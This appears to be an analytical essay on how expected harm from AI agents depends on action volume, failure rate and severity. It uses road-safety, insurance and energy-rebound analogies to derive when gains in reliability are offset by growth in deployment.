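# When AI deployment grows faster than each action gets safer: the formal conditions

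## Expected harm as volume, failure rate and severity

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools that let it take actions, such as searching a database, editing a file, issuing a refund or sending money. Companies that build and deploy agents work to make each action less likely to go wrong. The total damage depends on how likely an action is to fail, how many actions agents take, and how much damage each failure does. If the number of actions grows fast enough, the total rises even though each action has become safer.

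Road traffic has already gone through this. FHWA's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026), the long-run table of the US Federal Highway Administration, puts deaths per 100 million miles at 24.08 in 1921 and 4.41 in 1972. A mile of driving had become more than five times safer. Americans also drove about 23 times as many miles, and yearly deaths went from 13,253 to 55,600, the highest figure in the table. After 1972 safety won the race. The death rate fell to about a quarter of its 1972 level by 2024, miles grew only 2.6-fold, and deaths came down by almost a third. (A little of that fall may be a matter of counting, since from 1976 the table includes only people who died within 30 days of the crash.)

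| Year | Registered vehicles | Miles per vehicle | Deaths per 100 million miles | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 10.5 million | 5,244 | 24.08 | 13,253 |
| 1972 | 118.8 million | 10,605 | 4.41 | 55,600 |
| 2024 | 297.5 million | 11,071 | 1.19 | 39,254 |

Whether AI agents will follow the first or second half of that history depends on growth rates, and working out which requires definitions precise enough to calculate with.

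### The identity

An action is one call that an agent makes to a tool. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) separates calls that read or explore from calls that execute or write. Both kinds count here because a read can also do harm. It may disclose sensitive material to the model, as the survey *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out.

A harmful failure is an action that goes wrong in a way that can cause damage. A mistyped command that only returns an error message is not one. Three quantities then fix the total:

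- Deployment volume, N: the number of actions agents take in a period.
- Failure rate, p: the probability that one action fails harmfully.
- Severity, s: the average damage per harmful failure, where a failure that somebody catches in time enters the average as zero.

Expected harm for the period is their product:

H = N × p × s

If AI agents take 1 billion actions in a year, with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 and average damage of $1,000 per failure, the expected result is 10,000 failures and $10 million of harm. If engineers cut the failure rate tenfold, to 1 in a million, expected harm falls to $1 million at the same volume. But if agents also take 20 billion actions a year, the expected number of failures rises to 20,000 and expected harm to $20 million, twice the original figures despite the lower failure rate.

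Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, computes a language model's expected failures as the number of queries times the probability that one query fails, which is the first half of the product. The result depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Broadwater put 90 safety-related prompts to two small open models, 100 times each. If only harmful answers count, the results imply 5,361 failures per 100,000 queries for Gemma 3N E4B and 1,262 for GPT-OSS 20B. Adding cases where a model should have refused and did not raises the figures to 19,504 and 1,715. Adding gibberish as well leaves Gemma's figure unchanged and raises GPT-OSS's to 7,821. Depending on the definition, Gemma's failure rate is therefore about 4, 11 or 2.5 times that of GPT-OSS. (The prompts probe for unsafe behaviour, so none of these rates carries over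 to ordinary traffic.) The failure rate p and the average severity s should therefore use the same definition of failure. If gibberish counts towards p, those nearly harmless failures must also be included in s, which lowers the average.

A failure rate as low as 1 in 100,000 is also hard to detect before deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) notes that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At that rate, a test of 1,000 actions would show no failures 99 times in 100, but a billion actions after deployment would still produce about 10,000 failures.

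Jones and colleagues also find that risk often comes from the few queries most likely to trigger the bad behaviour. The failure rate is therefore an average over very different actions, and it changes when the mix of actions changes. Suppose, for simplicity, that nine-tenths of the billion actions only read and never do harm. All 10,000 failures then come from 100 million writes, which fail once in 10,000. The total harm is $10 million whether we count all actions or only writes, provided volume and failure rate use the same unit. But if writes grow from a tenth of the actions to a fifth, harm doubles, although the number of actions has not changed and no kind of action has become less safe. Such a shift is plausible, since Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, found that tools for changing things, as opposed to looking things up, went from 27% to 65% of agent tool usage in 16 months.

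Severity is the least certain of the three factors. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates agent failures by how far the harm could spread, whether anyone can reverse it, how autonomously the agent was acting and whether someone could detect the failure before it did damage. These criteria are sensible, but the ratings are judgements rather than measurements. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calculates a safety score as 1 minus the product of the probability that an agent violates a constraint and the expected severity of a violation, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. That product is p × s, measured per task. The score has no volume term, so it is useful for comparing agents but not for estimating total harm, since an agent gets the same score in one laboratory as in a million offices.

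They also keep safety out of their overall reliability average, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would look fine on average. Expected harm has the same problem, since H is the same for ten thousand failures at $1,000 each as for one failure at $10 million and 9,999 that cost nothing.

### From actions to tasks

Volume has parts of its own:

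N = number of agents × tasks per agent × actions per task

The parts of volume can change separately. On the roads, the number of vehicles grew elevenfold between 1921 and 1972, while the miles per vehicle doubled. For agents, the benchmark *Beyond Task Success* (2026) gives a rough idea of the number of actions per task. Three current models averaged between 14 and 18 tool calls per task on the 151 tasks they all solved. Harder tasks can take much longer. Another model, Kimi-K3.1-Pro, needed about 16 rounds of generation for a routine task and 51 for a strategy task. At 16 actions per task, the billion actions in the example could come from 625,000 agents doing 100 tasks each.

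People who buy or regulate agents usually think in tasks, so it helps to convert the rate. If each of n actions fails with probability p, independently of the others, then all of them go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one harmful failure in the task is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ n × p, when n × p is small.

If each task takes 16 actions and each action has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, multiplying the two gives a failure in 1 task in 6,250, so 62.5 million tasks produce the same 10,000 failures as before. Multiplying overestimates the share of tasks with a failure when the rate per action, p, is high. At p = 1% it gives 16%, while the exact figure is 14.9%, because some tasks contain two or more failures.

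The assumption of a constant failure rate is less secure. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested it by having models repeatedly look up the number assigned to a word and add it to a running sum. Most of the models almost always got the first step right, but accuracy per step fell as the task went on. When the researchers planted errors in a model's record of its earlier answers, the model made more errors later, even when its memory was long enough for the task. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect. A failure rate measured over the first few steps can therefore be too low for a long task.

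Other factors have the opposite effect. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) splits a task into the smallest possible steps and relies on error correction, so one failed step need not make the whole task fail. Volume also depends partly on the failure rate. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* reports that failed tool calls lead to extra diagnosis and retries. An agent with fewer ordinary errors may therefore finish the same task in fewer actions. Better agents could reduce the third part of volume while people's response to them increases the first two.

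### Reliability and elasticity

How much safer is an agent that succeeds in 99.9% of its actions than one that succeeds in 99%? The success rate has gone up by 0.9%, which sounds like nothing. Failures have gone from 10 per thousand actions to 1. For expected harm only the second comparison matters, so the useful measure of reliability is 1/p, the average number of actions between failures. It rises from 100 to 1,000. If volume and severity stay put, doubling reliability halves harm, whatever the starting point. (Rabanser and colleagues use the word more broadly, for consistency, robustness and predictability together.)

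The same measure governs how long a task an agent can get through. Under the simplest assumptions, a constant and independent error rate and no recovery from mistakes, Sinha and colleagues derive the length at which an agent still succeeds half the time. In terms of the failure rate it is the n that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.5:

n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 0.69 × 1/p

Here p is the chance, at each step, of an error that ruins the task, whether or not the error is harmful. An agent has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps if p is 1%, and 693 steps if p is 0.1%. The success rate per step rises only from 99% to 99.9%, but tasks ten times as long become feasible, which is one reason to expect people to use the agent differently afterwards.

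Economists would express how strongly use responds as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity that a 1% rise in another causes. If a bus company raises its fares by 1% and loses 0.4% of its passengers, the elasticity of ridership with respect to the fare is −0.4. Because both changes are percentages, the elasticity is the same whether one counts passengers per day or per year, or fares in dollars or euros.

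The deployment elasticity, ε, is the percentage rise in volume that a 1% rise in reliability causes:

ε = (percentage change in N) / (percentage change in 1/p)

For large changes the percentages compound. If ε is constant and reliability grows by a factor of k, volume grows by a factor of k^ε. After a tenfold gain in reliability, the billion actions stay a billion if ε is 0, become about 3.2 billion if it is 0.5, and 10 billion if it is 1. Severity can also change with reliability, for instance because people give more valuable work to an agent they trust. The severity elasticity, τ, is the percentage rise in s for a 1% rise in reliability. Whether a gain in reliability still lowers expected harm depends on ε and τ together.

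Measuring reliability by success rate would make ε meaningless. A move from 99% to 99.9% would count as a rise of only 0.9%, so almost any resulting change in use would look huge by comparison.

The word "causes" in the definition matters just as much. Between 1921 and 1972, American driving grew 23-fold and the number of miles per death grew 5.5-fold. Most of the increase in driving was presumably independent growth, which would have happened anyway because of rising incomes and cheaper cars. The number of vehicles grew elevenfold, and few buyers can have bought a car because the death rate had fallen. Calculating an elasticity of about 1.8 from the two figures would therefore be a mistake, because it would attribute all the growth in driving to safety. The problem is likely to be worse for AI agents, since their prices, abilities and reliability all change at once.

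### The same three factors in insurance and road safety

Insurers have long calculated expected losses this way. Bouska (1989), in *Exposure Bases Revisited*, writes them as the number of exposure units times frequency times severity. An exposure unit measures the amount of risky activity, such as one car insured for a month. Frequency is the number of losses per exposure unit, and severity is dollars per loss. The textbook *Basic Ratemaking* (2016) multiplies frequency by severity to get the pure premium, which is the average loss per exposure unit. The open textbook chapter *Premium Foundations* adds expenses and profit to the pure premium to get the price of a policy. In the example with a billion actions, the pure premium is one cent per action.

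Bouska warns that the exposure base is only a stand-in for the true exposure. A car in a locked garage and a car with a drunk driver on a crowded street each count as one car-month. Agents raise the same problem, because reading a public web page and transferring a company's savings each count as one action. Insurers deal with this by sorting customers into classes with their own rates, and anyone who estimates H for real agents would have to do the same with actions.

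Road engineers use the same three factors under other names. Nilsson (2004), in *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*, multiplies exposure, accidents per unit of exposure and injuries per accident. Connected Automated Driving's *Traffic safety* (2025), a guide to evaluating automated vehicles, uses exposure, risk and consequence. Nilsson's Swedish figures show how much exposure matters. Motorcyclists had five times as many accidents per kilometre as car occupants, but 40 motorcyclists died in a year compared with 350 car occupants, because the car occupants travelled 150 times as far.

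Nilsson also remarks that researchers seldom investigate how safety measures affect the amount of traffic. An insurer can mostly do without this knowledge because premiums rise when a customer buys more cars, but a society that wants less total harm needs it.

### What the identity leaves out

Expected harm is H = N × p × s, where N is the volume of actions, p is the failure rate and s is the severity of each failure. This is an accounting identity that holds whatever caused the volume, so it can't be used on its own to determine whether new users came because of a safety gain or a price cut. That requires the elasticities of volume with respect to safety and price, and evidence about their values.

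H also doesn't show who bears the losses. It is the same whether the $10 million falls entirely on the companies that run the agents or entirely on their customers and on strangers. But a company that bears its own losses has an added reason to hold back.

The expected number of failures is volume times failure rate whether or not the failures are independent, because expected values add either way. Broadwater presents this product as an approximation that assumes independent events, but the average doesn't require that assumption. Dependence between failures does change the spread of outcomes. Ten thousand scattered failures every year and a 1% yearly chance of a million failures at once have the same expected number, but the second is far worse, especially if damage grows faster than the number of failures that happen together.

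Some harm occurs without any action failing. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* observes that calls that are each permitted can add up to an outcome that is not. Counting actions one by one would miss this harm. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) sorts reported AI incidents into six mechanisms, only one of which is AI failure. Others include building systems to do harm, misusing ordinary systems, and deploying a system in a setting where it causes harm even when it works as intended. A more reliable agent may be more useful to someone committing fraud. Some effects, such as what heavy reliance on AI does to education, rarely take the form of countable incidents.

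## The condition for a safety gain to be cancelled

Suppose engineers make an agent 1% more reliable, so that it completes 1% more actions between failures. If nothing else changes, expected harm falls by about 1%. If people respond by giving the agent 0.4% more work, harm falls by only about 0.6%. If they give it 1.2% more work, the safety gain ends up increasing harm by about 0.2%.

### The threshold

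The general rule comes from taking logarithms of H = N × p × s, which turns the product into a sum:

ln H = ln N + ln s − ln(1/p)

A small change in a logarithm is a proportional change in the quantity itself. Dividing the change in each term by the change in ln(1/p) therefore gives

(percentage change in H) / (percentage change in 1/p) = ε + τ − 1

The −1 is the direct benefit of fewer failures per action. The elasticities ε and τ measure how much the responses of volume and severity offset that benefit. Harm falls if ε + τ is below one and rises if it is above one. The two responses can raise harm together even if neither would alone. With ε at 0.7 and τ at 0.4, for example, a 1% gain in reliability raises harm by 0.1%.

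This condition follows from the identity and is not a published finding about AI agents. Energy economists use a condition of the same form. *The Rebound Effect* (Dimitropoulos and Sorrell, 2006) shows that the elasticity of energy use with respect to efficiency equals the elasticity of demand for useful work with respect to efficiency, minus one.

Severity can rise with reliability even if the agent's work stays the same, because a company that trusts an agent may stop checking what it does. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) derives an elasticity of expected loss with respect to the level of automation, holding the probability of failure fixed, so losses grow only because more failures turn into harm. That effect belongs in s, where a caught failure counts as zero. The paper leaves estimating its elasticity to future work, so the numbers in this example are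 invented. If a 1% gain in reliability leads a company to increase automation by 0.5%, and each 1% of automation raises losses by 0.6%, then τ is 0.3.

The threshold is one only if reliability means 1/p. For an agent with a 1% failure rate, raising the success rate from 99% to 99.01% is an improvement of about a hundredth of a percent, but it raises 1/p by about 1%. If ε and τ used the success rate instead, the threshold for their sum would be

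(1 − p) / p

which is 99 at a failure rate of 1% and 999 at 0.1%.

### Large gains

For a large gain, volume grows in proportion to (1/p)^ε if ε is constant. With severity fixed, harm therefore varies as

H ∝ p^(1 − ε)

With ε at 0.5, a tenfold cut in the failure rate multiplies harm by 10^(−0.5), or 0.32. Harm therefore falls by 68%, compared with 90% if use did not grow. With ε at 1.5, halving the failure rate multiplies harm by 2^0.5, an increase of 41%. If severity also responds to the failure rate, the exponent on the failure rate becomes 1 − ε − τ.

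Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2014), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, define rebound as the percentage of the forecast reduction that people's responses take back. In the tenfold example the forecast reduction is 90% of the original harm and the actual one 68%, so the rebound is 24%. In general, if reliability grows by a factor of k and severity stays fixed,

rebound = (k^ε − 1) / (k − 1)

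A rebound figure means little without the size of the gain. For a very small gain, the rebound is ε. With ε at 0.5, it is 50% for a tiny gain, 24% for a tenfold gain and 9% for a hundredfold one. It shrinks because the extra actions happen at the new, lower failure rate. After the tenfold gain there are about 2.2 extra actions for each original one, but each carries a tenth of the old risk, so they add back about 22% of the original harm.

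Above the threshold, larger safety gains increase total harm by more. At ε = 1.5, halving the failure rate produces a rebound of 183%. A tenfold cut produces a rebound of 340% and would more than triple total harm.

All of this assumes that ε is constant. Heun, Semieniuk and Brockway (2025), in *Energetic and Economic Aspects of Rebound, Part I*, criticise energy studies for applying constant price elasticities to large efficiency gains, since these are usually good approximations only for small ones. The same caution applies to agents. If ε varies, the outcome depends on its average over the range of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Suppose ε is 1.5 while reliability doubles for the first time and 0.5 while it doubles again. Harm first rises by 41% and then falls by 29%, returning to its original level. Anyone who measured ε during the first doubling and extrapolated would have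 expected harm to double by the end of the second.

### Rising harm without backfire

So far we have assumed that volume changes only because of the safety gain. In practice it also changes for other reasons, and all of these changes affect total harm over time. Brüde and Elvik (2015), in *The turning point in the number of traffic fatalities*, state that road deaths increase as long as traffic grows by a larger percentage each year than the death rate falls.

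That version works well when the percentages are small, but it needs a correction for fast-changing technology. Harm rises exactly when N × s grows by a larger factor than 1/p. For example, a 50% fall in the failure rate is cancelled only by a 100% rise in volume. If volume rises by 80% instead, harm falls by 10%, even though 80 is more than 50.

We can tell from the growth factors whether deployment has outrun the safety gain, but not whether the gain backfired. For that, the gain itself must have caused enough of the growth. Gillingham and colleagues make the same point about energy, where demand can rise because of economic growth and other causes unrelated to rebound.

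In a hypothetical example, agents take 1 billion actions in year 1, fail once per 100,000 actions and do $1,000 of damage per failure, for a total of $10 million. In year 2, they take 3 billion actions, fail once per 200,000 and do $1,200 of damage per failure, so 15,000 failures cause $18 million of damage. Total damage rose because volume and severity together grew 3.6-fold, while the failure rate only halved.

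How much of the rise comes from each factor depends on the method of calculation. Changing one factor at a time from its year 1 value gives +$20 million for volume, −$5 million for the failure rate and +$2 million for severity. These add up to $17 million, more than twice the actual rise. Changing the factors one after another, and keeping each change, gives amounts that add up to the actual rise but depend on the order. The lower failure rate saves $5 million if it comes first and $18 million if it comes last.

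Energy analysts faced the same difficulty and mostly settled on the logarithmic mean Divisia index, or LMDI, for which Ang (2005), in *The LMDI approach to decomposition analysis*, provides a practical guide. As Roux and Plank (2022), in *The misinterpretation of structure effects of the LMDI*, explain, the method leaves no unexplained remainder, and statistical offices such as Eurostat use it. The first step is to calculate the logarithmic mean of the two totals, a kind of average that lies between them:

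L = (18 − 10) / ln(18/10) ≈ $13.61 million

Each factor's contribution is L times the logarithm of its growth:

- Volume: 13.61 × ln 3 ≈ +$14.95 million
- Failure rate: 13.61 × ln 0.5 ≈ −$9.43 million
- Severity: 13.61 × ln 1.2 ≈ +$2.48 million

The contributions sum to $8 million because the three logarithms sum to ln 1.8, and they don't depend on any order.

Jiang, Wu and Wu (2022), in *Driving Factors behind Energy-Related Carbon Emissions in the U.S. Road Transport Sector*, used the method on passenger transport. Between 2008 and 2017, population growth added 76 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and longer travel per person added 52 million, while lower energy use per passenger-mile removed 203 million. Emissions fell by 76 million tonnes because efficiency gains outweighed the growth in total travel. For the American road deaths discussed earlier, LMDI attributes an increase of about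 92,500 in yearly deaths between 1921 and 1972 to more driving, and a decrease of 50,100 to the lower death rate. From 1972 to 2024, more driving added about 45,200 yearly deaths and the lower death rate removed 61,500.

The failure-rate term also reflects changes in the mix of actions. Suppose again that only writes fail, and that they grew from a tenth of all actions in year 1 to a fifth in year 2. For the average failure rate to halve, writes must have become four times as safe, going from 1 failure in 10,000 to 1 in 40,000. An analyst could add the share of writes as a fourth factor, but Roux and Plank warn that people easily misread such mix effects. In their example, three sectors use the same energy per unit of output, and one grows 90-fold while the others grow fivefold. The mix can't affect total energy use in this case, yet LMDI attributes 11% of the increase to it. Roux and Plank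 recommend an alternative that compares each sector with the average.

The larger limitation is that LMDI doesn't identify causes. The $15 million it attributes to volume includes both growth that would have happened anyway and growth that the safety gain caused. Separating the two requires an estimate of what volume would have been in year 2 if the failure rate had stayed at 1 in 100,000.

Say that volume would have been 2.4 billion actions. Perhaps prices fell and agents learned new tasks, which would have brought most of the growth regardless. Assume also that severity would have risen to $1,200 anyway. Without the gain, harm would have been 24,000 failures at $1,200 each, or $28.8 million. Someone who expected the gain to leave volume at 2.4 billion would have forecast half of that, $14.4 million. Actual harm was $18 million. The gain therefore saved $10.8 million of the $14.4 million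 forecast, a rebound of 25%. The elasticity is

ε = ln(3 / 2.4) / ln 2 ≈ 0.32

Deployment grew faster than each action got safer, but the safety gain still cut harm by more than a third. Dividing the logarithm of all the growth in volume by the logarithm of the growth in reliability would have given an ε of 1.58 and led to the false conclusion that the gain had backfired.

Whether a safety gain is cancelled depends entirely on how many actions there would have been without it, which nobody observes. Every row below has 3 billion actions and $18 million of harm in year 2.

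| Year 2 volume without the gain | Harm without the gain | ε | Rebound | Effect of the gain on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 billion | $36.0 million | 0 | 0% | −$18.0 million |
| 2.4 billion | $28.8 million | 0.32 | 25% | −$10.8 million |
| 1.5 billion | $18.0 million | 1 | 100% | none |
| 1.0 billion | $12.0 million | 1.58 | 200% | +$6.0 million |

Since reliability doubled, the gain backfired only if it more than doubled volume, that is, if agents would have taken fewer than 1.5 billion actions without it. This condition is often easier to judge than an elasticity, because a company that might not know its ε may well know whether it would have deployed half as many agents at the old failure rate.

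Severity can change the answer too. If the rise in severity from $1,000 to $1,200 happened only because companies trusted the safer agents with more valuable work, harm without the gain would have been $24 million at a volume of 2.4 billion. The gain would have saved only $6 million of the forecast $12 million, a rebound of 50%.

Conversely, a safety gain can backfire even as total harm falls. Suppose a recession would have cut volume from 1 billion actions to 400 million, but halving the failure rate kept it at 1 billion. At $1,000 per failure, harm falls from $10 million to $5 million, but without the safety gain it would have fallen to $4 million.

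Comparing companies instead of years wouldn't remove the problem, because a company planning to run millions of agent actions has more reason to pay for a reliable agent. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell describe the same effect for cars. People who expect to drive long distances have a reason to buy efficient cars, so those cars would cover more miles even if efficiency had no effect on driving. They cite a study in which a method that ignored this two-way causation overestimated the short-run rebound by 88% and the long-run rebound by 53%, although other factors may have contributed. A simple comparison of users of reliable and unreliable agents would probably make ε look too high.

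### When harm peaks

Rapid growth in volume usually doesn't last. If it slows while the failure rate keeps falling at the same pace, harm peaks and then declines, even though volume is still growing. Koornstra's *The Evolution of Mobility and Road Safety* (1992) models traffic growth with S-shaped curves that level off at a saturation volume.

One of those curves, the logistic, gives a simple formula for the peak. Volume on this curve grows at a rate of r × (1 − N/K), where r is the growth rate at the start and K is the saturation volume. If the failure rate falls at a steady rate d and severity is constant, harm peaks when the two rates are equal:

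N/K = 1 − d/r

If volume starts out growing at 60% a year and the failure rate falls at 15% a year (both continuously compounded), harm peaks when volume reaches three-quarters of saturation. If the failure rate falls at 30% a year instead, harm peaks at half of saturation. If the failure rate falls faster than volume initially grows (d > r), harm falls from the start.

Koornstra thinks road deaths must rise to a single peak and then fall if traffic grows towards a limit and risk falls steadily. Rising traffic and falling risk aren't enough to produce a peak, so Brüde and Elvik object to looser statements by Oppe and Hauer that explain it by those two trends alone. If traffic grows at a constant 6% a year and the death rate falls at a constant 5%, deaths rise forever. Brüde and Elvik also tested whether earlier trends already implied the peaks that many rich countries reached around 1970,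 by fitting curves to traffic and death rates in six countries up to the peak and extending them.

In Sweden and Denmark, the curves predicted the peak to within a year. They put Norway's peak in 1985, when it actually came in 1970, and the Dutch peak in 1997, when it came in 1972. For Great Britain and the United States, the earlier trends implied no peak. In those four countries, the death rate fell faster after the peak than before it. The annual decline went from 1.9% to 3.3% in the United States and from 2.8% to 5.2% in Norway. Brüde and Elvik conclude that countries with rising deaths can't rely on the trend reversing by itself.

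The predicted dates deserve little weight, because the traffic curves for Great Britain, the Netherlands and the United States explained less than a tenth of the variation in yearly growth. The faster fall in the death rates is better established. Brüde and Elvik suggest that new safety policies such as speed and alcohol limits helped, but they didn't test this.

Evidence from poorer countries also suggests that a peak can take a long time to arrive. In *Traffic Fatalities and Economic Growth*, Kopits and Cropper (2003) studied 88 countries from 1963 to 1999. Road deaths per person rose with income until it reached about $8,600 a year in 1985 international dollars, then fell, while vehicle ownership kept rising. Deaths per person started to fall only when deaths per vehicle fell faster than ownership grew.

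### A floor under the failure rate

Harm can peak and then keep declining only if the failure rate keeps falling. If the failure rate reaches a floor, harm grows in step with volume and severity, and it stops growing only when they do.

To continue the two-year example, suppose severity stays at $1,200 after year 2 and volume growth halves every year, from 200% to 100%, 50% and 25%. The failure rate either keeps halving or stops falling at 1 in 400,000, the level it reaches in year 3.

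| Year | Actions | Harm if the failure rate keeps halving | Harm if it stops at 1 in 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 billion | $10.0 million | $10.0 million |
| 2 | 3 billion | $18.0 million | $18.0 million |
| 3 | 6 billion | $18.0 million | $18.0 million |
| 4 | 9 billion | $13.5 million | $27.0 million |
| 5 | 11.25 billion | $8.4 million | $33.8 million |

In the first case, harm is below its year 1 level by year 5, even though agents take more than 11 times as many actions. In the second, harm keeps rising until volume levels off at about 14 billion actions, when harm is about $43 million a year. The two cases are identical for the first three years, so data from those years couldn't distinguish them.

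Road research provides some support for floors. Kopits and Cropper observe that deaths per vehicle fall with income and then level off. Koornstra expects the death rate to approach zero in the long run but the injury rate to settle above it. A floor could therefore apply to minor failures but not to the worst ones, and average severity would then fall too.

Still, a failure rate that has stopped falling may yet fall further. In the late 1990s, TR News, the magazine of the US Transportation Research Board, reported that airlines worldwide had been losing about 1.4 aircraft per million flights for ten years. The number of large jets was expected to almost double by 2016, which at the same loss rate would mean nearly one destroyed aircraft a week. GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, warned in 2000 that fatal accidents in American commercial aviation could rise to 9 a year by 2007. Two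 commissions had already called for an 80% cut in the accident rate by that date.

US airlines had 71 fatal accidents between 1983 and 2000 and 23 between 2001 and 2017, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, which used figures from the country's accident investigators. The average fell from about four a year to fewer than one and a half, and the fatal accident rate dropped by about 80% between the two periods. The categories may not match GAO's exactly, but the difference from a forecast of 9 a year is large.

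## What energy economics adds

Economists have argued since the nineteenth century about whether more efficient machines save fuel. AI agents pose a problem with the same structure. Economists have developed ways to break down how fuel use responds to efficiency, and have often tried to measure that response.

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal. James Watt's engine needed far less coal than Thomas Newcomen's older design to do the same work, yet coal use soared after Watt introduced it because many more industries could afford steam power. Borenstein (2013), in *A Microeconomic Framework for Evaluating Energy Efficiency Rebound And Some Implications*, points out that the redesign also made engines more compact and mobile, so fuel economy was not the only reason for the growth.

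Economists returned to the question around 1980. Daniel Khazzoom objected that forecasts of the savings from California's appliance standards ignored rebound. Leonard Brookes, chief economist at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, went further and argued that efficiency raises energy demand across the whole economy. In 1992 Harry Saunders named this idea the Khazzoom–Brookes postulate and found that standard models of economic growth imply it under a wide range of assumptions. Gillingham and colleagues object that Saunders's model treats energy-intensive goods as perfect substitutes for other goods, which builds in backfire. A model in which producers must combine inputs in fixed proportions would build in zero rebound.

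### Kilometres per litre and actions per failure

Energy efficiency is the useful work a machine does per unit of energy, such as the kilometres a car travels per litre of fuel. Dividing the kilometres driven by the kilometres per litre gives the fuel burned, just as dividing the number of actions by the actions per failure gives the number of failures. The rule that Dimitropoulos and Sorrell derive for energy therefore has the same form as the condition for agents.

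They go on to split useful work into the number of machines, their capacity and how much people use each one. The elasticities of factors in a product add up, so

elasticity of energy use = (elasticity of number + elasticity of capacity + elasticity of utilisation) − 1

Each term has a rough counterpart for agents:

| Energy | AI agents |
|---|---|
| Litres of fuel | Harmful failures |
| Kilometres driven | Actions |
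| Kilometres per litre | Actions per failure |
| More cars | More agents |
| Bigger cars | Wider permissions |
| More kilometres per car | Longer running hours |

The three parts can respond very differently. A household with a more efficient refrigerator is unlikely to run it for more hours, but may buy a second one or a larger one. Likewise, a company whose support agent already runs around the clock can't run it for more hours, but it can add agents or let the existing one issue refunds as well as answer questions.

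Suppose a 1% gain in reliability leads companies to run 0.3% more agents, run each one for 0.2% longer, and widen the agents' permissions so that each takes 0.1% more actions per hour. The deployment elasticity ε is then 0.6. If the wider permissions also raise the average damage per failure by 0.2%, the severity elasticity τ is 0.2, and harm falls by only 0.2% for each 1% gain in reliability.

Studies of cars usually measure the distance people drive, so they miss buyers who respond to better engines by choosing heavier cars. The effect they miss can be large. *Estimating the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect Using Empirically Identified Structural Vector Autoregressions* (Bruns, Moneta and Stern, 2019) cites figures showing that, over recent decades, American cars gained 80% in horsepower and 12% in weight, while their fuel economy improved by only 6.5%. A study that counted only agents' actions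 would similarly miss companies that responded to safer agents by letting them move money.

The response also depends on how much people already use. Rebound from better heating should shrink quickly once a home is warmer than about 22°C. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell note that rebound tends to be higher among poorer households, which are further from having all the heating they want. By the same reasoning, companies that have barely begun to use agents should respond more than those that have already automated most of what they can. This pattern doesn't always hold, since Gillingham and colleagues found price elasticities in low- and middle-income countries in a similar range to those in rich ones, although the data were poor.

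### Prices as a stand-in for efficiency

Efficiency is hard to study directly, because in most data it varies little. Energy prices vary much more. Since

energy cost per kilometre = fuel price / kilometres per litre,

a driver saves the same amount per kilometre whether the price of fuel halves or the car becomes twice as efficient. If drivers respond to both in the same way, researchers can use the response to price as a stand-in. With a price elasticity of driving of −0.10, for example, a 10% gain in efficiency reduces fuel use by about 9% instead of 10%, a rebound of 10%.

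Many researchers estimate rebound more crudely, from the price elasticity of energy demand. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell give typical long-run values of −0.3 to −0.4, which would imply a rebound of 30–40%, but they expect this figure to be too high. When energy prices rise, people insulate their homes, and the insulation stays when prices fall again. An efficiency gain resembles a fall in price, so elasticities estimated from years of rising prices overstate the response to it.

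People also buy more efficient machines when energy becomes expensive, which cuts energy use even if they do just as much heating or driving. To remove this effect, they derive

price elasticity of useful work = (price elasticity of energy use + price elasticity of efficiency) / (1 − price elasticity of efficiency)

For example, suppose a 1% rise in price reduces energy use by 0.35% and raises efficiency by 0.1%. The elasticity of useful work is then (−0.35 + 0.1) / 0.9, or about −0.28, so the rebound is about 28%, not 35%.

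People may not respond to efficiency the same way they respond to price. Gillingham and colleagues cite one study in which drivers responded less to fuel economy than to fuel prices, one that found no difference, and one in which they responded more. Drivers may respond more to prices because they see them at every fill-up, or more to fuel economy because they expect changes in it to last longer.

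How agent use responds to the price of running a model is an obvious but imperfect stand-in for how it responds to safety gains. A price cut lowers the cost of every action, while a safety gain lowers only the part of that cost that comes from failures and supervision. Companies that cut supervision spending may also differ from those that respond to cheaper models.

Two-way causation makes any such estimate harder. Kenneth Small and Kurt Van Dender, whose work is the source of the earlier example of long-distance drivers who choose efficient cars, used three linked equations. In these equations, the distance people drive depends on the number of cars and the fuel cost per mile, the number of cars depends on their price and on expected driving, and efficiency depends on fuel prices, regulation and expected driving. Ordinary regression, which estimates an equation as if influence ran only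 one way, produced the overestimates of 88% and 53% mentioned earlier. With an overestimate of 88%, a true short-run rebound of 10% would be estimated at about 19%.

To study agents this way, researchers would need something that changed agents' reliability but did not otherwise affect how much companies wanted to use them. A new model rarely qualifies, because its price and abilities usually change too.

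### Safety that costs money or time

Khazzoom assumed that efficient appliances need not cost more to buy. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell disagree, and point out that a high-efficiency boiler in the UK cost £200–300 more than a conventional one when they were writing in 2006. They therefore add a term for capital cost:

elasticity of energy use = −1 − (energy-cost elasticity of work) + (capital-cost elasticity of work × efficiency elasticity of capital cost)

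Suppose that lower running costs alone would raise heating by 0.3% for each 1% gain in efficiency. Each 1% gain also raises the boiler's price by 0.5%, and a 1% higher price reduces heating by 0.2%, mainly because people buy fewer or smaller boilers. The formula gives −1 + 0.3 − 0.1 = −0.8, so rebound is 20% instead of 30%.

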